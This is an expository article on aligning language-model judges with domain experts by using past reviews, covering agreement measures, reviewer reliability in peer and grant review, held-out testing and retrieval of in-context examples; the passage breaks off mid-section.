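# Using past expert reviews to align language models' judgements with those of domain experts

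## Past reviews, language-model judges and measures of agreement

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, ranks, or accepts and rejects pieces of work. People now use such judges on research proposals, scientific papers, medical answers and business plans, which normally need a specialist to assess them, and the models' verdicts often differ from the specialists'. One remedy is to use past expert reviews. For example, a funding panel might have scored 200 research proposals from 1 to 10, and a model has to give the next proposal the score the panel would have given. The panel may never have written down what it values, or may have done so badly, but the 200 scores show how it judged proposals in practice.

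Each of those 200 records is a past review. It identifies the item and gives the verdict, and a full record also has the reviewer's reasons, the reviewer's name or code, and a date. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, collected such records from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Each record has an overall rating, separate marks for soundness, presentation and contribution, the reviewer's confidence, written strengths, weaknesses and questions, and an anonymous reviewer code. The code helps to show whether low marks come from a harsh reviewer or a weak batch of papers. The date matters for testing, as explained below.

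There are three ways to use past reviews:

- place a few in the prompt as in-context examples, often after retrieval, which is a search for the stored reviews of the most similar items;
- extract general rules or a checklist from them, and give the model this written guidance as instructions;
- fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the reviews so that its weights change.

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language-model judges, lists putting examples or rules in the prompt and training on human verdicts among the usual ways to steer a judge. It also sorts judges by input (one item, a pair or a longer list) and output (a score, a ranking or a selection). Proposal 201 calls for a single score for a single item, which is awkward because the model has no other proposal to compare it with unless somebody supplies one.

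### Judging from instructions alone

All three methods start from the zero-shot judge, which sees instructions but no past reviews. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) reported an early test of such a judge against specialists in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 questions on dietetics and 25 on mental health, had two models answer each, and asked ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and GPT-4 which answer was better. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 64% of the time in dietetics and 60% in mental health, where chance would give about 50%. The experts agreed with one another 75% and 72% of the time. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement to 68% and 64%, though with only 25 questions in each field, a four-point gain may reflect a single question.

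The experts' explanations showed that they marked down misleading or harmful advice that GPT-4 did not flag. GPT-4 also tended to treat a more detailed answer as clearer. Lay people agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields, and Szymanski and colleagues suspect that this agreement comes from training models on lay people's preferences.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer comparisons are less one-sided. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez gave 300 ICLR 2026 papers to three providers' models, along with reviewing instructions and a rating scale running from 0 to 10 in steps of two. The conference had rejected 100 of the papers, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, its highest category. The researchers matched the three groups by topic and removed any sign of the decision from the files. These are the median ratings:

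| | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones, but none distinguished posters from talks. The second result may be partly an artefact. ICLR's decisions rest partly on the human ratings, so those ratings were bound to follow the categories, and an average of several reviewers' ratings can be 5.33, while a single model rating has to go from 4 to 6. Gemini's high ratings are harder to dismiss as an artefact. It gave the typical rejected paper a 6, which on this scale means marginally above the acceptance threshold. Missing comparisons with rival methods came up more often in the models' written criticisms, while computing costs came up more often in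 the human reviewers'.

Medicine gives a similarly mixed result. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, asked models to mark clinical answers that physicians had already marked, using the same published marking schemes. They counted a model as agreeing when it came within one point on a five-point scale, or within 10% of the full mark on the longer scales. They used agreement between physicians as the yardstick. For each task, the best of three leading models did as follows:

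| Task | Best model | Agreement with physicians | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for difficult published cases | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning on a 19-point scheme | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| Decisions on managing patients | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Emergency-department diagnoses | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |

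The table overstates the models' performance because each row shows only the best-scoring model, chosen after the results were known. On the 19-point scheme, Gemini reached 68%, but GPT-5 reached only 30% and Claude 28%. No model was consistently strict or lenient. Claude gave the difficult published cases an average of 71% of the marks, compared with the physicians' 88%, but marked the emergency cases slightly more generously than the physicians did. A hospital could not have used these results to choose a judge for a sixth task. It would also need some physician scores from past reviews of that task.

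*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detailed instructions and longer reasoning could bring models' labels into line with experts' on five sets of texts from finance, law and biomedicine. The models received the experts' own annotation guidelines. Four models with a plain prompt averaged between 64% and 69% accuracy, and the best of them ranged from 86.5% on one legal dataset to 47% on another. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average of all four. Two models built for long reasoning did slightly better, but rarely by a statistically significant margin. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these accuracy figures are out of date. The result is still relevant to the use of past reviews, because the models got about a third of the labels wrong with guidelines that were enough for the experts.

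However, on three of the five medical tasks of Buckley and colleagues, the best model agreed with physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another, though by only a single point on the 19-point scheme. The gap in agreement that past reviews could help close therefore varies by model and task, and is sometimes small or absent.

### Measures of agreement

Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from what they count as agreement. Seven measures recur.

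- Exact match is the share of items on which the model and the expert give the same verdict.
- Mean absolute error is the average distance between their scores, whichever of the two is higher.
- Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared distance, so one large miss costs more than several small ones that add up to the same distance.
- Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and compares the order in which the two place the items, whatever the scores themselves.
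- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the item that the expert prefers.
- Balanced accuracy is the model's accuracy on the items the expert accepted and its accuracy on those the expert rejected, averaged with equal weight.
- Kappa is agreement between judges after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, as a fraction of the most that could remain.

Suppose the panel gave four proposals 4, 5, 6 and 7. One model gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9, and another gives them 5, 6, 5 and 6. Neither model matches any of the panel's scores. The first has a mean absolute error of 2 and a perfect rank correlation of 1, while the second has an error of 1 and a rank correlation of 0.45. A funder with money for two proposals should use the first model, because it picks the same two as the panel, but the second is more useful to an applicant who wants to know roughly what score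 to expect. The first model is also much easier to correct, since a handful of past scores would show that it scores two points too high.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human reviewers on 50 ICLR 2026 papers, using the versions that the reviewers had seen. The reviewers' average score was 4.3 and GPT-5's was 6.8, but their rank correlation was 0.60. Llama 4 and Qwen3, two models with openly available weights, both averaged 7.9, with rank correlations of −0.02 and 0.09. Subtracting a constant from GPT-5's scores would make it a usable judge, but the same correction wouldn't help the other two, whose scores carried almost no information about which papers the reviewers preferred.

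*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the prompt can bring a model's scores closer to human scores while barely changing how well its ranking of papers matches the human one. The study tested ten prompts with one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. With a basic review form, the model scored papers 1.460 points above the human average, with a mean absolute error of 1.577 and a rank correlation of 0.377. A longer prompt added reviewing guidelines and told the model to be selective and to choose the lower rating when undecided. With that prompt, the average excess fell to 0.199 and the error to 0.942, but the rank correlation rose only to 0.387.

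The prompt had lowered the marks without reordering the papers. The standard deviation of the model's errors confirms this, since it barely changed, from 1.157 to 1.153. The square of the root mean squared error equals the squared average error plus the squared standard deviation. The root mean squared error fell from about 1.86 to 1.17, almost entirely because the average error shrank. Another of the ten prompts supplied historical score patterns and told the model to mark down its first impression, usually by a point. It brought the average mark within 0.052 of the reviewers' but gave the worst ordering of the ten, at 0.321.

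Qin and colleagues also trained SciBERT, a much smaller text model, on the conference's own ratings. On papers it had not been trained on, SciBERT reached a rank correlation of 0.607 and an error of 0.790. The best zero-shot prompt reached a correlation of 0.423. So the papers' text held a good deal of information about reviewers' ratings that DeepSeek's scores did not reflect.

### A worked example of kappa

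Raw agreement can mislead when the only verdicts are accept and reject, because two judges who decide at random will still agree on many items. Suppose an expert and a model each accept 40 of 100 items, and both accept 25 of the same items.

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Expert rejects | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 25 acceptances and 45 rejections, so raw agreement is 70%. Two judges who each accepted 40% of items at random would both accept 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of them and both reject 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Chance agreement is therefore 52%. Kappa divides what the model achieved beyond chance by what it could have achieved:

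κ = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. Balanced accuracy on the same table is the average of 25/40 and 45/60, or about 69%. A model that rejected everything would get 50%.

The correction for chance matters most when one verdict dominates. If the expert and the model each accept only 5 of 100 proposals, with 2 in common, raw agreement is 94%, chance agreement is 90.5%, and kappa is 0.37, almost the same as before. A funder who saw only "94% agreement" would not know that the model rejected three of the five proposals the expert accepted. For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more.

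Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found the same divergence in practice. In one study, raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59. Across the studies that reported each measure, the median was 0.83 for raw agreement (13 studies), 0.78 for kappa (10 studies) and 0.69 for correlation with experts' scores (13 studies). These medians come from different studies, so they don't describe one typical judge. Agreement also depends on the choice of reference. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on 51%.

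These figures mean little without human agreement, which is how often experts agree with one another on the same items, because it limits how closely a model can be expected to match them. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judging whether answers were correct had an average kappa of 0.612 with one another, so a model with a kappa of 0.6 on that task would agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other.

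### Held-out items and later items

A fair test uses held-out items, whose expert verdicts the model has not seen in training or in its prompt. A model that has seen the panel's verdict on proposal 17 can repeat it without having learned anything about proposals. The 200 past reviews have to supply both the examples the model learns from and the test items, so each review kept for testing leaves one fewer to learn from.

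Verdicts can also leak in less obvious ways. In the clinical data of Buckley and colleagues, many answers respond to the same patient case, so training a judge on some of them would reveal how physicians mark that case. The researchers therefore kept all the answers to each case together when they divided the data. Choosing a prompt by its results on the test items is a milder leak, since part of the chosen prompt's advantage will be luck. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the prompt for their comparison of four models this way.

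The model's original training data may also have included the reviews if they were public. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez switched off web search and chose models whose training data ended before the ICLR 2026 submissions. Qin and colleagues used the ICLR 2024 reviews, which had been public for much longer, and acknowledge that the models may have been trained on them.

The choice of held-out items also matters. The panel could set aside 40 of its 200 proposals at random, or the last 40. With a random draw, the test proposals share reviewers and fashionable topics with the training ones, and the training set may contain an earlier version of a test proposal. The model also learns from reviews written after the ones it must predict, which is impossible in use. Holding back the last 40 is closer to the real task of judging proposal 201, when topics have changed, some reviewers have left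 and the panel may have grown stricter. Scores on later items will usually be lower for these reasons, but they better predict how the model will perform in use. The SciBERT result above comes from the easier kind of test, since its training and test papers belonged to the same year's submissions.

If a model agrees less with the panel on later proposals, it may have learned quirks of the old ones, or the panel may have changed its standard. In the second case, a model that learned the old standard accurately will keep applying it after the panel has dropped it.

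### Agreement with experts and being right

Every measure above treats the expert's verdict as the correct answer. If the panel rejects a proposal that would have succeeded, a model that would have funded it is marked wrong, and a model that repeats the panel's mistake is marked right. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) similarly distinguishes reliability from validity for panels of models, where four judges can agree with one another and all be wrong by a human's standard. The same objection applies to human panels wherever their verdicts can be checked against an outside fact, such as a confirmed diagnosis or the later record of a funded project.

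Buckley and colleagues explicitly acknowledge that a judge fitted to a group of physicians reproduces that group's standard and does not assess the medicine independently. The judge also reproduces any inherited bias, meaning systematic errors it learned from the past reviews.

High average agreement over hundreds of papers can also hide faults in a language-model judge, whose verdict on a particular paper may still depend partly on how confidently it is written. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model write a more confident and a more cautious version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, with instructions not to change the scientific content. The confident versions fared better across the models they tested. Rewriting the papers to sound like native or non-native English writers had a much smaller effect, which varied from model to model.

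## How far experts agree with one another

A model can learn a panel's standard from past reviews only to the extent that the panel's members share one. If one member would have scored a proposal 4 and another 8, the recorded score depends on which of them reviewed it, and a model can't predict that from the proposal. When researchers have had several experts judge the same items independently, they have usually found low agreement.

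### Journal and conference papers

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined the results of 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. They averaged the results separately for two types of measure. Kappa averaged 0.17 across 26 results, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.21. The other 44 results were correlations, which they converted to the scale of the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between manuscripts rather than from reviewers scoring the same manuscript differently. These averaged 0.34, so about two-thirds of the variation was disagreement between reviewers.

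Even 0.34 is probably too high. Larger studies found less agreement: the expected value was 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for a study of 500. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies are published mainly when they report high agreement. Giving large studies more weight produced an average of 0.23. Agreement did not differ detectably between disciplines, or between reviewers who knew the authors' names and those who did not.

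NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice tested how often a second set of reviewers would reverse a decision, which an author can't work out from a kappa of 0.17. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first test in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. As chairs of the 2014 conference, they divided the reviewers at random into two committees and had both review about a tenth of the submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe a larger version from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* That test split the reviewers at random separately for each paper. The kappas below are calculated from the published counts.

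| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two independent decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on accepting or rejecting | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In 2021, two committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1% of them. About half the list of accepted papers would have changed with different reviewers. The figures count 118 papers as agreed rejections because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, disagreement rises to 26.6%, though both committees would probably have rejected many of them anyway.

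The committees agreed least about which papers belonged in the conference's two highest categories. In 2021 the first set of committees chose 29 papers for these categories and the second set chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The language models that could not tell ICLR's talks from its posters may therefore have failed at something that human committees can't do reliably either.

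### Grant proposals

The largest recent study of grant review, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), could use 89,284 of the 134,991 reviews it collected from four Norwegian funders, all on a scale from 1 to 7. The intraclass correlation for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. By convention, 0.75 counts as good, and reaching it would take between 8 and 14 reviewers per application. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) found a correlation of 0.26 for single reviews in 23,414 ratings from the Austrian Science Fund.

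Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that correcting for each reviewer's general leniency or strictness would cut average disagreement by only about 1.5%. Reviewers mostly differed over particular grant applications. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed roughly 15% more than others, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Specialists may see more to argue about, or funders may send them the hardest applications.

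The Foundation Dam had the lowest reliability of the funders, even though its reviewers' scores were the closest together. Its applications all scored within a narrow band, so even small differences between reviewers changed their ranking. This effect makes extreme results from other studies hard to interpret. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) found no agreement among 43 reviewers about the quality of 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), but these were all strong applications. According to *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, several of the studies with the lowest reliability had covered only part of the range of applications, such as the top 18%, and analyses of the full range gave higher values.

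At the other extreme, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* reports very high agreement on European fellowship and training proposals. It measured agreement by the distance between scores, and most of the proposals were strong. Its reviewers could therefore have given similar scores, like those at the Foundation Dam, without agreeing on which proposals were best.

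Panels usually discuss proposals before they settle their scores, but discussion can increase agreement within a panel without increasing agreement between panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, ran mock NIH panels and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) describes a similar result from two panels that scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed with each other no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores had.

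Reviewers of proposals for observing time on ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, agreed more often after panel discussion than before it. After discussion, two reviewers put a pair of proposals in the same order 63% to 71% of the time, according to *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026). Those reviewers sat on the same panel, so we can't tell from these figures whether another panel would have agreed with them.

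### How TASTE built better labels

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to obtain more reliable expert verdicts on AI safety research proposals for *TASTE*, a benchmark that Anthropic published in August 2026. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell which of two proposals an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged them, and four researchers saw each set of three. They first worked alone, giving each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and describing their confidence in the set as weak, medium or strong. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and each researcher revised their own scores and confidence. For every 15 proposals, the schedule allowed 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion, or ten minutes per proposal in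 total.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the other pair, who had taken no part in the discussion. This avoided counting the kind of convergence seen in the NIH panels. Chance agreement is 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
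| Any | 53% | 49% |

Agreement rose from 53% to 68% only when discussion was combined with the confidence filter. Discussion alone slightly lowered agreement, and the filter alone raised it only to 59%. The contribution of discussion is uncertain because the difference between 59% and 68% is only about one standard error, given samples of 70 and 58 preferences. Baig and colleagues also averaged the discussion partners' original scores, which gave 57% agreement. They take this as a sign that discussion added information that averaging did not, but the 57% is based on just 44 comparisons.

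For the benchmark, they kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. The two proposals could come from different research questions, since the scores used a common scale. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The best model they tested chose the labelled proposal 60% of the time.

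It was hard to estimate how well people would do on these pairs, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues therefore randomly picked the score of one of the two researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller. They then checked whether the labelled winner had the higher score. It did 77% of the time over 85 pairs, and the other seven pairs produced only ties.

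This procedure resembles giving the two proposals to different people, so a generous scorer can reverse the order. The usual comparison uses only the pairs where another researcher scored both proposals. In their blog post on the benchmark, Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on this comparison, but only 50 of the 92 pairs qualify. Some of the six-point gap may come from removing differences in how people use the scale, and the 50 pairs may also be easier.

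Both figures depend on a small number of proposals and people. Leaving out the four most frequent proposals reduces the benchmark to 52 pairs and human agreement to about 70%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, while four of the ten supplied none. The test of the filters used the same data that produced the 77%, so the gain may be smaller on new proposals.

The filtering removes close comparisons. Of the 135 proposals, 85 do not appear in the benchmark, and neither does any pair that the labeller scored one point apart. A funding panel spends much of its time on such cases. A panel that can fund 20 proposals has to choose between the twentieth and the twenty-first, and a model's score on TASTE is weak evidence of how it would choose. If the panel filtered its own 200 past reviews this way, it would get cleaner examples, but far fewer of them, and mostly from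 its most confident members.

### The limit that noise sets

The limit that low agreement places on a model, which *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) also notes, is higher than the reviewers' agreement with one another, and a simple description of review scores shows by how much. Cortes and Lawrence divide each score into three parts:

score = shared opinion of the paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

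Leniency accounted for only about 9% of the variance in the 2014 scores, so it can be left out here. Let F be the variance of the shared opinion and E the variance of the reviewers' own opinions, and suppose that those opinions are independent of one another and of the shared part. Two reviewers' scores then have only the shared opinion in common, and their correlation is

r = F / (F + E)

If r is 0.25, E is three times F. Set F to 1 and E to 3. One reviewer's scores then have a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A perfect predictor of the shared opinion has a standard deviation of 1 and a covariance of 1 with the reviewer's scores, so its correlation with that reviewer is

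1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5

This is the square root of r. Averaging four reviews keeps the shared opinion intact but divides E by four, so the average has a variance of 1 + 3/4 = 1.75. The perfect predictor's correlation with it is

1 / √1.75 = 0.76

For an average of n reviews, the limit is the square root of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). The expression under the root is the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of an average, which Hesselberg and colleagues used to find that funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers. With r at 0.25, it gives the following correlations:

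| Reviews in the average | Correlation with one further reviewer | Correlation with a second average of the same size | Correlation with a perfect predictor of the shared opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The value of 0.25 is realistic for machine-learning conferences. At NeurIPS 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion, close to the 0.57 in the table for averages of four. In 2014, the committees' averages correlated at 0.55. Each average covered at least three reviews, which implies a correlation of about 0.29 between single reviews, so the reviewers probably shared less than half of a typical score. Cortes and Lawrence give a higher estimate for 2014. In their fitted model, the shared part made up half of a typical score once leniency was removed.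 They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55, but single reviews that correlated at 0.5 would produce averages that correlated at 0.75 or more.

These limits change what counts as a good result. SciBERT, the small text model that Qin and colleagues trained, reached a rank correlation of 0.607 with ICLR ratings. If each rating was an average of four reviews, and ICLR reviewers agree about as much as NeurIPS reviewers do, the highest correlation it could have reached was about 0.76. In TASTE, the labeller and the second researcher agreed 77% of the time, but a model could match more of the labels than that. Suppose that the two researchers each pick the shared preference with probability p, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77, and p is about 0.87. A model that always picked the shared preference would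 then match about 87% of the labels.

A model can also match reviewers better than they match each other and still be far from perfect. In the table, a further reviewer correlates at 0.38 with an average of four. A model that reached 0.5 would beat that reviewer but fall well short of the 0.76 that a perfect model would reach. The reviewer's match is lowered by personal opinion that the others don't share, while a model that has learned only what reviewers have in common avoids this. This may partly explain why the best model exceeded human agreement on three of the five medical tasks of Buckley and colleagues.

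Such a model doesn't necessarily judge papers better than the reviewers do, because their shared opinion can be partly wrong. Suppose that half of the variance in that opinion reflects the papers' merit, half reflects how fashionable their topics are, and merit and fashion are unrelated. If reviewers correlate at 0.25 with one another, a model that detects only fashion will correlate at 0.35 with each of them. It will look better than any reviewer on agreement alone, even though its scores are unrelated to merit and each reviewer's scores have a 0.35 correlation with merit.

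### Noise or a difference of standards

The calculation treats each reviewer's own opinion as random error. Researchers in this area disagree mainly about whether that is fair, and the answer affects what a model should learn from past reviews. If individual opinions are noise, the best target is the average of as many reviews as possible, but if they reflect different standards, averaging discards some of the experts' knowledge.

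One reason to treat disagreement among reviewers as noise is its effect on applicants. If another plausible choice of reviewers would have reversed a rejection, the applicant lost by chance, even if every review was well argued. Hesselberg and colleagues compare review to a thermometer, which nobody can rely on if two readings of the same temperature differ by 3°C, however good the reason for the difference. Some of the variation also has no good reason behind it, because reviewers misread proposals and the same reviewer may score an application differently on another day.

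Averaging several reviewers' scores also seems to help. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* cites a study of 1,561 reviews of 280 applications in which the average score predicted the funding board's decision better than a single reviewer's score did. Given one funded and one unfunded application, the average would rank the funded one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 62% for a single score. But this is weak evidence that averaging gives a better measure of an application's quality, because the study compared scores with the board's decisions and not with the later success of the research.

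The opposite argument is that a panel should include different views. Bornmann and colleagues quote the statistician John Bailar, who took too much agreement as a sign that an editor had chosen reviewers who were too alike. They also quote the sociologist Liv Langfeldt, who held that low agreement may show that a panel covers the range of competent views on what makes research valuable. A generalist and a specialist will often disagree about a proposal because each can see things that the other can't. This argument fits the extra disagreement among subject experts in the Norwegian data and the finding that general leniency explains almost none of the disagreement.

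Cortes and Lawrence add that consistency is worth having only if the decisions are also correct. For example, two committees that accepted papers by counting their references would agree perfectly. Some errors are unavoidable, and Cortes and Lawrence would rather these varied, because a consistent error shuts out the same kind of paper every time. They also found no significant correlation (0.05) between reviewers' average scores for papers accepted in 2014 and those papers' citations seven years later. Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. These results cast some doubt on the idea that the valuable part of reviewers' opinions is the part they share. But citations are a poor measure of merit, and the correlation among accepted papers suffers from the same narrow range as the Foundation Dam's scores.

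Evidence about the causes of disagreement is more useful here than agreement figures. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions in TASTE and had a language model classify 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
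| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work make up about a third of the total. These are mistakes or gaps that nobody would want a model to learn. When experts weight criteria differently, they differ in their standards. In one discussion, a researcher ranked a proposal first because it was a simple and necessary first step, while her partner marked it down because it wasn't novel. Each understood the other's reasons, but their rankings hardly changed. Different expectations about facts are harder to classify, since one side will eventually turn out to be wrong but nobody knew which at the time.

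The NeurIPS chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, found a similar mixture when they showed the people who had overseen the disputed 2021 papers what the other committee had written. These people called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45% and said the other committee was right in 7%. The 7% probably understates the number of mistakes, because people tend to defend decisions they have already made. In some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. In those cases the lone dissenting opinion was correct, and averaging would have diluted it.

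Some disagreement among experts reflects their different standards and some is mostly noise, so neither side is right about disagreement in general. To tell which kind it has, a panel needs records of who wrote each review and why. If a reviewer's departures from the average recur on similar proposals, they are part of that reviewer's standard, and otherwise they are closer to noise.

The difference matters most when a model learns a single standard from everyone's reviews. Suppose half of a panel values novelty and the other half values feasibility. A novel but risky proposal gets 9 from the first group and 3 from the second, a safe but dull one gets 3 and 9, and a middling one gets 6.5 from both. The averages are 6, 6 and 6.5. A model that had learned the combined standard perfectly would rank the middling proposal first, although no panel member would.

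## Experiments that put past reviews in the prompt

The simplest way to use past reviews is to put some of them in the prompt and ask the model to judge a new item the same way. This doesn't require training a model or putting the panel's standard into words, so a funder with 200 past reviews could try it in an afternoon. Adding a few examples corrected large errors in some experiments, changed almost nothing in others, and made some models worse at judging.

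### How a system picks the reviews to show

A model could read all 200 reviews along with their proposals, but a very long prompt costs more and may be harder to follow. Many systems therefore retrieve a few similar cases. For the funding panel, this would take five steps:

1. Store each past proposal with its score, the reviewer's reasons and the date.
2. Run the text of each proposal through an embedding model, which turns it into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions.
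3. Do the same with the new proposal, and calculate its similarity to every stored one.
4. Keep the k most similar proposals, where k is a small number such as three.
5. Put them in some order, add the instructions and the new proposal, and ask for a verdict.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the new proposal's vector is (3, 4) and two stored proposals have the vectors (4, 3) and (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5. The similarities are (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and (15 + 0)/25 = 0.60, so the system would retrieve the proposal with the vector (4, 3) first.

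Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, multiply this similarity by a weight that reflects how well each stored example has worked before. Every weight starts at 1. An example's weight rises by α(1 − ρ) when it accompanies a correct verdict and falls by αρ when it accompanies a wrong one, where α is a step size and ρ is the system's overall accuracy. With 70% accuracy and a step of 0.1, a correct verdict adds 0.03 and a wrong one subtracts 0.07, so an example that accompanies correct verdicts 70% of the time keeps its weight on average. A weakness of this rule is that an example that happens to resemble easy items will gain weight whether or not it helped.

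The finished prompt for the funding panel might look like this:

> Below are three research proposals that a funding panel scored from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), with the panel's reasons. Score the new proposal as this panel would, and give the main reason for your score.
>
> Past proposal: [full text]. Score: 4. Reasons: the sample is too small to detect the effect.
>
> Past proposal: [full text]. Score: 8. Reasons: the question is modest, but the team already has the data to answer it.
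>
> Past proposal: [full text]. Score: 5. Reasons: the idea is good, but there is no plan for recruiting patients.
>
> New proposal: [full text].

These past proposals resemble the new one in subject, but not necessarily in quality. Comparing two proposals on the same subject that scored 4 and 8 can usefully show what made the difference to the panel. But the average of three retrieved scores would predict the new proposal's score poorly. Even if all three past proposals were exactly as good as the new one, and each score came from one reviewer whose scores correlated at 0.25 with a colleague's, the average would correlate at only 0.71 with the reviewers' shared opinion.

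### What examples convey and how they distort

The scores in the examples show how the panel uses its scale. This should help a judge like GPT-5, which scored ICLR papers 2.5 points higher than the human reviewers did. The reasons show what the panel counts as a strength or a fault. The mix of verdicts also suggests how often the panel says yes (the base rate), but a few examples convey this poorly. If a panel funds 10% of proposals, four examples picked at random will include no funded proposal about 66% of the time. Choosing two funded and two rejected proposals shows the model both outcomes, but suggests that the panel funds half of all proposals.

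Research on GPT-3 and similar models around 2021 found that they tend to favour the label that occurs most often among the examples in the prompt, and also the label of the last example. If most of the past reviews in a prompt are rejections, or the last one is, the model is therefore more likely to reject the next proposal, regardless of its quality.

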